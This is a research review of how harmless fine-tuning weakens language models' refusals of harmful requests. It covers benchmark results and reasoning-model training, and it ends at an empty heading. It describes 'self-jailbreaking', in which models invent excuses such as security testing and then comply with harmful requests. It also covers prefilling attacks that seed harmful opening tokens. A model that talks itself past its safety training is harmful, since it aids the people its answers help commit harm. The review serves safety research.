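Accuracy rose in all sixteen cases. The harmful-output rate rose in eleven and fell in five, and most of the changes were small. Training on GSM8K raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5% and its harmful-output rate from 5.1% to 6.9%. The same data cut Qwen3-4B's harmful-output rate from 27.0% to 8.5%. Excluding Qwen3-4B, the harmful-output rate changed by more than 3 percentage points only for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ and Qwen3-8B on ARC.

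Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from learning to lay out answers in the expected format. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B scored 19.3% on ARC, whose questions mostly have four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The marking program looked for answers in a set format, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues concede that they may have underestimated models that laid out their answers differently. The fine-tuned models became more useful to someone who needs answers in that format, but they may have learned less mathematics or science than their scores suggest.

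The harmful-output rate generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore get a safer model than one who stops early to save money.

### When a single letter counts as harmful

The rise in Qwen3-8B's rate from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on ARC is an artifact of the training data's format. Every answer in that data is a single letter, and some models learned to reply to everything with a letter, including requests for help with something harmful. A real increase of this size would be the most alarming result in the table.

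Llama Guard labelled many of these single-letter replies unsafe, although a single letter cannot help anyone commit a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show this with a version of Qwen3-4B trained on ARC, and report that training on ARC and BoolQ more generally led to incoherent answers and unreliable judgments. They suspect that such exchanges are too unlike Llama Guard's training data. Much of the jump for Qwen3-8B is therefore probably due to mislabelling, although nobody has relabelled the answers to find out how much.

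True-or-false answers are harder to interpret. Replying "True" to a bigoted question can endorse the bigotry, but Llama Guard also marked as unsafe a reply of "False" to a request for instructions, which means nothing. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on BoolQ, but this may be partly because its answers became too short to be harmful. Its improvements after training on GSM8K and Science10k are more believable, because those data sets teach a model to write full explanations.

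To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to another language model. Versions of Qwen3-4B with higher perplexity also tended to have higher measured rates of harm. The researchers also suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the task, for example by giving a multiple-choice model harmful questions in multiple-choice form. That would reveal more about the risk in actual use than asking the model for an essay.

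### How the choice of test reverses the result

Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 5.1% to 6.9% after fine-tuning on GSM8K also depends on the mix of prompts, because its rate fell on SORRY-Bench but rose on part of BeaverTails. BeaverTails supplied 1,200 of the 1,840 prompts in the combined test, and a larger share of SORRY-Bench prompts could have turned the rise into a fall.

Another study of the same model and data found almost no change. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K three times with different seeds. They tested it on 288 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of mostly blunt requests for harmful help. Each time, the rate fell from 0.7% to 0.3%, or from two harmful answers to one.

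Neither result supports a confident claim that learning school mathematics makes this model safer or more dangerous. Both effects are much smaller than that of training on Alpaca, which raised the same model's rate to between 34% and 59%, depending on the seed, in the tests by Cao and colleagues.

### Is the model just damaged?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at many things at once, so weaker refusals might be one symptom of general damage. For example, *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes a model whose score on general instructions fell from 6.32 to 5.89 after it was fine-tuned on that same task, while its answers to harmful requests in Korean also got worse.

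They then trained a multilingual model called Tiny Aya Global to summarise news stories in one sentence. This time the training improved the summaries, by 8.2 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference version. Even though the model got better at this task, its harmful-output rate in Korean rose by 4.5 points, with a margin of error of less than 3.

A fine-tuned model can also become less safe in a way that tests of its knowledge don't reveal. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of HarmBench requests it refused dropped from 87.0% to 57.5%.

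### Training in other languages

Many people fine-tune models to work better in their own language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured how this affects safety. They had a Gemini model write 1,000 harmless questions and answers modelled on Dolly, checked them by hand and translated them into eight other languages. They trained six small models on each language version, with three seeds each. They evaluated 357 models in all on SORRY-Bench, in English and in translations that native speakers had corrected.

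The language of the training data made a large difference even when the test was in English. The table gives the share of harmful English requests that three of the smallest models complied with after one epoch.

| Model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
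| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful requests more than doubled in all three cases. These runs used a fairly aggressive LoRA setting, but a gentler one still raised the rate to between 37% and 45%. Qwen3-0.6B's rate fell, probably because the training had damaged the model, as it also complied with fewer harmless requests.

Compliance with harmful requests changed less in English for the larger models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but it could change sharply in the language used for fine-tuning. Gemma-3-4B's compliance barely changed after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. The original models usually complied less in other languages than in English, so some of the rise may reflect greater fluency after training, though the answers would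 be just as harmful.

General ability did not reliably predict these changes in harmful compliance. Hawkins and colleagues gave the multilingual models a short version of MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. As harmful compliance rose, scores tended to rise for Gemma-3-1B but fall for Llama-3.2-1B.

The larger Qwen models in this study again show how much the result can depend on the test. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters complied with fewer SORRY-Bench requests after training. But when Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the original Dolly and tested it on AdvBench and HarmBench, its rate rose from 3% to between 25% and 32%. The training also differed, so the test may not fully explain the contrast. However, Qwen models start with high rates on SORRY-Bench, which leaves room for a fall, and near-zero rates on the blunter requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, where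 almost any change must be a rise.

### What decides the direction

The starting rate limits how far a model can move either way. Qwen3-0.6B began at 83% and fell, and Qwen3-4B began at 27% and fell on three of four tasks. The chat models that began with the least toxic language became more toxic. But a model with a high starting rate does not always improve. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Mistral's Ministral-8B began at 24% and reached between 77% and 92% after training on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions.

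The kind of data matters more consistently. Cao and colleagues trained seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,600 examples from each of five data sets, with three seeds, which gave 21 runs per data set. They counted the runs in which the rate of harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points:

| Training data | Content | Runs with a rise of at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 |
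| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Broad training in following instructions usually weakens refusals, while training on a narrow task with a fixed kind of answer usually does not. This helps explain why Qi and colleagues found large effects and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found mostly small ones.

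The exception is OLMo-2-13B, an open model whose rate rose by 23 to 35 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a data set that was harmless to the other six models. The judges in this study could label an answer incoherent instead of harmful, which should have kept meaningless replies from inflating the rates.

Training on code also weakened safety the most in an earlier study that included commercial models. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, trained GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples each of summarising, coding, translating and classifying. They then asked each model to do harmful versions of similar tasks, such as writing malware or translating hateful statements.

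Training on code raised the average rate across the four kinds of request from 39% to 51% for GPT-4o-mini, from 11% to 18% for Gemini and from 37% to 71% for Llama. Training on summaries of scientific papers changed all three averages by no more than a percentage point. Individual results varied more, and some fell, but each is based on only about 50 prompts. The rates for translation are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI lets its models translate much material that it doesn't let them write.

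The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends on more than the subject of the training data. In medicine, training on MedQA exam questions left refusals largely intact, while training on the open-ended consultations in *SafeTune* weakened them badly. The models and tests were different, but the contrast fits the idea that the form of the answers matters.

Comparisons of published medical models also give mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, gave medical versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B lower safety scores than the originals, and the drop was larger for the 32B model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical training consistently improved safety in one family of models, UltraMedical, and reduced it in three others.

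Researchers disagree about how the number of epochs affects the rate. Fraser and colleagues point out that Qi and colleagues saw a small decrease between one and five epochs, while another group saw a general increase. Much of the change can happen early. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with clearly weaker refusals, the rate had risen by a median of 9 of its eventual 22 points after only 200 examples.

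Very long training can lower the rate of harmful outputs. When Hawkins and colleagues trained their multilingual models for five epochs, harmful compliance often fell to zero, apparently because the models could no longer answer properly.

The training method can matter as much as the length of training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on the three instruction data sets raised its rate of harmful outputs from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Training all of its weights on the same data raised the rate to between 54% and 84%.

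Fine-tuning in a language other than English usually changed harmful compliance more, whether it rose or fell. In about two-thirds of the cases that Hawkins and colleagues compared, harmful compliance rose more when a model was trained and tested in another language than when the same model was trained and tested in English. For the smallest Llama and Gemma models, the rise tended to be larger in languages with more text online. Testing only in English can miss these increases. Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful English requests after training in another language, even as its compliance in that language rose sharply.

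## Does training models to reason raise the rate?

Training a model to imitate long written reasoning usually raises its rate of harmful outputs, often by tens of percentage points. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to raise the rate less, and one study found a small average decrease. But in that study the rate rose for the chat models, and other researchers report very high rates for some models trained by reinforcement learning.

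A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A trace can run to thousands of words of attempts, checks and changes of plan. Training on GSM8K solutions barely changed most models' rates of harmful outputs, but those solutions are only a few lines long, so the results are weak evidence about training on full traces.

### Two routes to a reasoning model

One way to train a model to reason is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. A developer has a stronger model solve many problems, keeps the traces that end in a correct answer, and trains another model to reproduce them. People often call this distillation. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, for example, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 20,480 mathematics problems that a 32-billion-parameter model had solved. The new model learns the style of the traces as well as the mathematics.

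The other route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model learns from its own attempts and a program checks only the final answers. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), RLVR has driven most of the recent gains in reasoning. Because the reward doesn't directly depend on the reasoning trace, the trace can wander or even become unreadable as long as the final answer is right.

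RLVR usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training algorithm tries to maximise

J = E[f(x, Y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a training problem, Y is an answer from π, the model being trained, and f(x, Y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. E means the average over problems and answers, so the first term is the model's accuracy. In the second term, π₀ is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ would rarely write. β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, training can change the model's behaviour a lot for a slight gain in accuracy.

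Ordinary SFT has no such penalty. It also trains the model on answers from another source, while RLVR trains it on answers it already gives some of the time, which may change its other behavior less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tests this idea by comparing how much safety models lose when they are trained for the same tasks on a larger model's answers, on their own correct answers, or with reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues cite it as one of several studies that link reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own answers.

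### An average that hides the rises

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the models they started from, all in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Two were trained with SFT and six with RLVR. Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, and HarmBench's classifier labelled the answers. The harmful-output rate rose by an average of 24.8 percentage points after SFT (margin of error about 2 points) and fell by 3.2 points after RLVR (margin about 1 point).

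Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning without the usual loss of safety, but their results for individual models are less reassuring. BeaverTails supplied 1,000 of the prompts, so the averages mostly reflect it. "Instruct" refers to Alibaba's chat versions.

| Starting model | Training | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
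| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO algorithm) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

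Both falls come from a mathematics model that started at 62.6% and already refused few prompts. Without those two runs, the average change over all five prompt sets is a rise of about 2.4 points instead of a fall of 3.2.

These drops in the rate may not mean the answers became safer. Cho and colleagues also used a separate model to score each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4. In the run where the rate dropped from 62.6% to 38.0%, the average score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. HarmBench's classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers, so the model's answers may have become less clear without becoming much less harmful.

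The chat models are the better test of whether refusals survive, and all three rates rose. The rises of 0.6 and 2.8 points could be chance, but the 32B model's rise of 5.8 points probably is not, since its margin of error is about 3 points even without pairing the prompts. The harmfulness score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four prompt sets combined, the 32B model's rate hardly changed.

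SFT still did far more damage to the same 32B model, but it also taught the model far more. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, RLVR raised accuracy from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one extra problem, while the two SFT models reached 53.3% and 60.0%. The RLVR model may have kept more of its refusals because training changed it less overall.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a harder set than GSM8K, from 64.6% to 78.2%, but its BeaverTails rate rose by only 2.1 points. However, Qwen2.5-7B is a pretrained model, not a chat version, so it is a poor guide to how RLVR affects trained refusals.

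### What the theorem covers

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why RLVR should leave safety alone. They assume that each answer follows one of several solution paths. For a given prompt, path r has a fixed chance g(r) of giving a correct answer and a fixed chance s(r) of giving a safe one. If training maximises J perfectly, it multiplies the starting probability of each path by a weight

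w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Paths that succeed more often become more common. The average safety of the answers then changes by no more than

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

E[w] is the average weight across the starting model's paths. Cov(s, w) is the covariance of safety and weight, which is the average of s × w minus the product of their averages. The vertical bars denote the size of the change, regardless of its direction. The derivation in fact shows that the change is exactly this large.

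Suppose a model has two equally likely paths. One always succeeds and is safe half the time, so g = 1 and s = 0.5. The other always fails and is safe 90% of the time, so g = 0 and s = 0.9. Average safety starts at 0.70. With β = 1, the weights are e, or about 2.72, and 1. After training, average safety is

(2.72 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9) / (2.72 + 1) ≈ 0.61

Dividing the covariance, −0.172, by the average weight, 1.86, as the formula requires, gives the same drop of 0.09. If both paths were equally safe, the covariance would be zero and average safety would not change, however much accuracy improved. Training therefore preserves average safety only if successful paths are no less safe than the others.

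The penalty provides little protection when the successful paths are less safe. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their 32B model and 0.0001 for their 7B models. At β = 0.001, the successful path in the example takes nearly all the probability, and average safety falls to 0.50. For such cases, Cho and colleagues give a second bound, based on how much the probabilities of the paths have changed. In the example this bound equals 1, which rules out nothing because a probability can never change by more than 1. The theorem therefore guarantees little, but these numbers do not predict how far a real model would move, because real training stops well before it reaches the theoretical optimum.

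A more basic problem is that the theorem covers only the prompts in the training data, because both terms of J are averages over training problems. Requests for help with a crime are not among them, so training neither rewards nor penalizes any answer to such a request. The theorem therefore describes the safety of the model's answers to mathematics problems, which were already unlikely to be harmful. The model uses the same weights for everything, so learning algebra can still change how it responds to a criminal request, and J does not limit that change.

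Cho and colleagues suggest that safety is preserved if the reward is zero outside the target task. This would work if the developer included harmful requests in the training data and gave every answer to them zero reward. All answers would then have equal weight, and the penalty would discourage any change. But their own training data was mathematics, so the case for RLVR depends on the measurements, not on this argument.

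A model can stay close to its starting point on one kind of prompt and move far from it on another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured the KL divergence between DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, and the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The divergence was 8 on questions about current events and 346 on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause, because the distilled DeepSeek model that DeepScaleR's developers started with already had divergences of 12 and 357.

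### Excuses in the reasoning

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, report much larger rises. They tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on undisguised requests from StrongREJECT. The original models gave harmful answers to under 5% of the prompts, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%, although their extra training covered only subjects such as mathematics, science and code. Yong and Bach list two of the nine as trained only by reinforcement learning.

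The traces show how the models arrived at many of these answers. A model often begins by writing that the request is harmful or illegal. It then adds an excuse that the user never gave. For a request about theft, it might write that the user could be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other excuses are that the question is hypothetical, that it is for a story or for teaching, that the act might be legal somewhere, or that some good could come of it. The model then starts planning the answer.

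Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safety training, and here the model writes the text that gets past its own. The s1.1 models did this after training on only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found none of the most common excuse phrases in that data.

They used GPT-5 to find the excuses. When checked against human labels on 250 traces, it flagged 93% of the traces that contained an excuse, and 94% of the traces it flagged did contain one. Excuses preceded between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so a large share of harmful answers must have other causes.

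Ordinary forgetting poorly explains the answers that followed an excuse, because in more than 85% of these cases the model correctly described the request as harmful in its trace. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether each prompt was safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every prompt in StrongREJECT is harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

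An excuse might only be a symptom of a decision to comply that the model had already made. To test this, Yong and Bach identified two patterns in the internal activity of s1.1-7B, one linked to complying and the other to treating a request as harmful. In 102 traces they had labelled by hand, an excuse strengthened the compliance pattern by 3.1 units on average and weakened the harm pattern by 2.9. They then kept the text before each excuse and had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse. The new sentences barely changed either pattern.

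When Yong and Bach strengthened the harm pattern just after an excuse, the model refused more often. Adding excuses from s1.1-7B to harmful prompts also got past the safety training of the original Qwen model and of a model from another family. This is good evidence that the excuses help to cause the harmful answers. They are not enough by themselves, because after Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with a few safety examples included, about 37% of its safe answers still followed a trace containing an excuse.

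### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested s1.1-32B and found a large rise in the rate of harmful outputs after supervised fine-tuning. Their results for reinforcement learning conflict, and they tested it very differently.

| | Cho and colleagues | Yong and Bach |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,418 from five sets | 313 from StrongREJECT |
| Judge | HarmBench's classifier | GPT-5, scoring from 1 to 5 |
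| Counts as harmful | A clear and substantial case of the harmful behaviour | Any score above 1 |
| Starting models' rates | 10% to 63% on BeaverTails | Under 5% |
| Format | A bare template ending in "Let's think step by step" | Each developer's recommended settings, with reasoning fixed at 500 tokens |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning | Six, all from Qwen2.5 | Two, listed as from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 |

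Yong and Bach use a much lower threshold for counting an answer as harmful. Their judge gives a 2 to an answer that is mostly unhelpful but contains one non-trivial detail, and HarmBench's classifier would probably classify many such answers as harmless. The threshold cannot explain the whole rise, because the starting models stayed under 5% by the same standard. But it may exaggerate the rise if reasoning models write longer answers, because a long answer, even a cautious one, is more likely to include one useful detail.

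Differences in test format may also have contributed to the different results. Cho and colleagues told the starting models to think step by step too, and left out the markers that normally surround a user's message. Leaving out those markers raised compliance in some of the models that Xie and colleagues tested. If it also did so in Cho and colleagues' tests, the starting rates were unusually high and left less room for a rise. Yong and Bach's limit of 500 tokens could have made the measured rise larger by cutting off some traces before an earlier objection came up again.

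Yong and Bach list two models as trained only by reinforcement learning. But one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on DeepSeek's reasoning traces, according to a footnote. Its high rate may therefore come largely from SFT.

That leaves UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, whose starting point the researchers give only as "Qwen3". If its developers began with the pretrained version, it never had the chat version's refusals, so reinforcement learning could not have removed them. Ren and colleagues found that the pretrained Qwen3-14B already gave the most harmful grade of answer to 20.0% of HEx-PHI prompts. The only evidence that reinforcement learning alone causes a jump to 60% or more is therefore one model whose starting point is uncertain.

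### Later tests

Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence on supervised fine-tuning, because they changed only one part of the training data. They trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B on two versions of the same mathematics problems, one that included the full reasoning and one that kept only the final solution and answer. GPT-4.1 scored the responses to HEx-PHI, and only the top score of 5 counted as harmful. They also searched the responses for phrases that typically signal an excuse.

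| | Before training | Final solutions only | Reasoning and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH500 | 77.8% | 82.4% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| Responses with an excuse | 6.3% | 31.0% | 67.3% |
| Harmful-output rate | 20.0% | 23.3% | 53.7% |

Training on final solutions alone raised the rate of harmful outputs from 20.0% to 23.3%, a difference that could be chance with HEx-PHI's 330 prompts. Adding the reasoning produced most of the gain in accuracy and nearly all of the rise in harmful outputs. Training on full reasoning also substantially raised the rates of two other pretrained models, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B, while training on final solutions had much smaller effects.

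Across successive checkpoints of the model trained on reasoning, the share of responses with an excuse rose and fell with the harmful-output rate, with a correlation of 0.98. The model trained on final solutions showed no such link. Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach a general habit of persisting through obstacles, and that the model then treats its own refusal as another obstacle. This explanation fits the excuses that Yong and Bach found, but the correlation cannot prove it. The full traces contain far more text than the final solutions, so some of the difference could come from training on more tokens.

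The experiment shows that training a model to imitate long reasoning makes it more likely to answer harmful requests. But these models were also pretrained versions, so the experiment does not measure how much of its safety training a chat model would lose.

Reasoning training can also make models less likely to decline harmless questions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave factual questions to three related 32B models. The chat model left 2,492 unanswered, compared with 76 for a version trained by SFT on reasoning and 63 for one trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the questions all three attempted stayed at about 17%, so the extra answers did not reflect better knowledge. If either kind of training makes a model more inclined to answer in general, it could also weaken refusals of harmful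 requests.

The effect is not universal, however. The SFT models that Kini and colleagues tested refused 83% of a set of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the matching chat models. The SFT models also answered almost none of the factual questions correctly, which suggests that training had damaged them.

Kini and colleagues compared the two routes on toxicity. They gave models 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and scored the outputs with Perspective. The average score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% for models trained by reinforcement learning and 41.9% for models trained by SFT. A separate group of distilled models averaged only 20.3%, even though distillation is also a form of SFT, so the choice of traces and starting model must matter a great deal. Despite their low toxicity scores, the distilled models resisted only 20% of attacks on HADES, a set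 of adversarial prompts, while the chat models resisted 80%.

The score of 31.4% is some evidence that reinforcement learning raises toxicity, but it has the same weakness as the Nemotron result. Two of the models in that group, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, began as distilled models. The group still scored 11 points above the distilled group, which may mean that reinforcement learning added toxicity of its own. But the groups contained different models, so the gap may have another cause.

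None of this work settles what RLVR does by itself. Ren and colleagues came close by training the same pretrained model with RLVR on the same problems and for the same number of updates as in SFT, but they reported no safety results for the RLVR model. That model also learned much less, reaching at most 19.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0% after SFT. A fair test would start from one safety-trained chat model, train it to the same accuracy with each method, and use the same prompts and judge throughout.

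Developers can use RLVR for safety as well as for mathematics and code. According to *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), they commonly follow SFT with reinforcement learning that rewards a reasoning model for final answers that comply with safety rules. The training data then includes harmful requests, so the model is directly rewarded for answering them safely.

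## Why can harmless training data weaken refusals?

Harmless training data probably weakens refusals because refusing depends on a small, easily disturbed part of what a chat model has learned. After fine-tuning, most models researchers have examined can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but they refuse fewer of the harmful ones. Researchers disagree about where the disturbance happens and how much of it comes from the training data rather than the training settings.

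### The first few words of an answer

A chat model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly teaches a model to begin this way, and does much less to stop it from continuing a harmful answer that has already begun.

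Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. That rate fell to 2.1% when researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. When they started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

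Ordinary safety training rarely teaches a model to refuse after the opening words of a response. People who write example refusals decline at once, and they don't naturally write answers that start giving harmful instructions and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

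Benign data can disturb the openings of refusals because chat models also learn fixed openings for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Task data often omits these and starts with the answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1, while one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 and changes the weights much more. The first updates therefore strongly affect how the model begins its answers, and Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that this also disrupts the openings of refusals.

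Harmless training data can weaken refusals early in training. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise dialogues, its harmful-output rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 steps, and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

They also tested the idea directly by limiting how far training could move each token's probability from its original value. If training has already made a token ten times as probable, their weak limit leaves the next update at about 89% of its normal size, while the strong limit they used on the second to fifth tokens cuts it to 2%. The table gives Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-output rate after training with no limit, with the weak limit throughout, and with stronger limits on the first five tokens.

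| Training data | No limit | Weak limit on all tokens | Stronger limits on the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Deliberately harmful examples | 88.9% | 86.2% | 4.6% |

Protecting the opening tokens helped greatly against harmful training data, but the weak limit accounted for nearly all the benefit against benign data. The limited runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, when most of the damage usually happens, and this may explain part of the benefit. Qi, Panda and colleagues report that the limit mattered more. Either way, the benign results are better evidence that small, gradual changes preserve refusals than that the first five tokens are special.

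### From recognising harm to refusing it

A model may refuse less because it can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart and refuse less anyway. Cao and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by examining the internal activity of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models.

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Cao and colleagues fitted probes that separated harmful from harmless requests in the original chat models, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Fitting a new probe to each version could have shown only that the information was still present, perhaps in a different form.

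At the last token of the request, the old probes still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in every version of the model. Given one of each, they scored the harmful request higher at least 99.8% of the time, even in a version that now complied with 92% of harmful requests.

The picture changed a few tokens later, at the last of the markers that hand the turn to the assistant. The model computes the first word of its answer here. The researchers measured how far apart the two kinds of request were with

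d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores

In versions whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points, d′ at this position fell to a median of 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in the other versions. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the ones a model went on to answer had moved furthest.

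This is strong evidence against simple forgetting. It is also consistent with the reasoning models that correctly describe a request as harmful and then answer it. But a probe can detect information in a model's activity that the model doesn't use, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different data sets, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer, so they may have lost some of their ability to recognize harmful requests.

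The signal can persist even while a model is writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the assistant's turn markers partway through such an answer. The model's internal activity at those markers clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction became clearer as the answer got longer.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose that harmless training disrupts a narrow pathway near the model's output, which normally turns recognition of harm into a refusal. Their main tool is Fisher information, which measures how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in the weights. For each harmful request, they calculated the gradient g, which shows how the log-probability of a refusal responds to each weight. They then averaged over requests:

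F = average of g gᵀ

If training changes the weights by a small amount δ, the average squared change in the refusal's log-probability is roughly δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the refusal is to changes in different directions. F is effectively low-rank when a few directions account for most of this sensitivity. In the starting model, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. A change in the direction to which refusals are most sensitive could therefore disrupt them while leaving answers about science mostly unchanged.

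In one experiment, training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 Alpaca examples raised its harmful-output rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same training raised the rate from 0% to 59.6% in a version that had first been trained on about 10,000 extra refusal examples. In that version, the highest sensitivity of refusals in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, while a comparable measure for science questions rose 1.2-fold. Refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but compliance words gained more.

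The evidence for a pathway specifically in the last layers is weaker than it looks. A refusal's gradient tends to grow as the refusal becomes less probable, so the higher sensitivity may partly result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. But the model does very little processing between the last layer and the choice of the next word, so this test would succeed almost wherever the problem began. Cao and colleagues saw the change emerge much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

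Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples weakened Llama's refusals and also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The two effects are easier to separate in Qwen2.5-7B, because its harmful-output rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell by less than 5 points.

### Which examples do the damage

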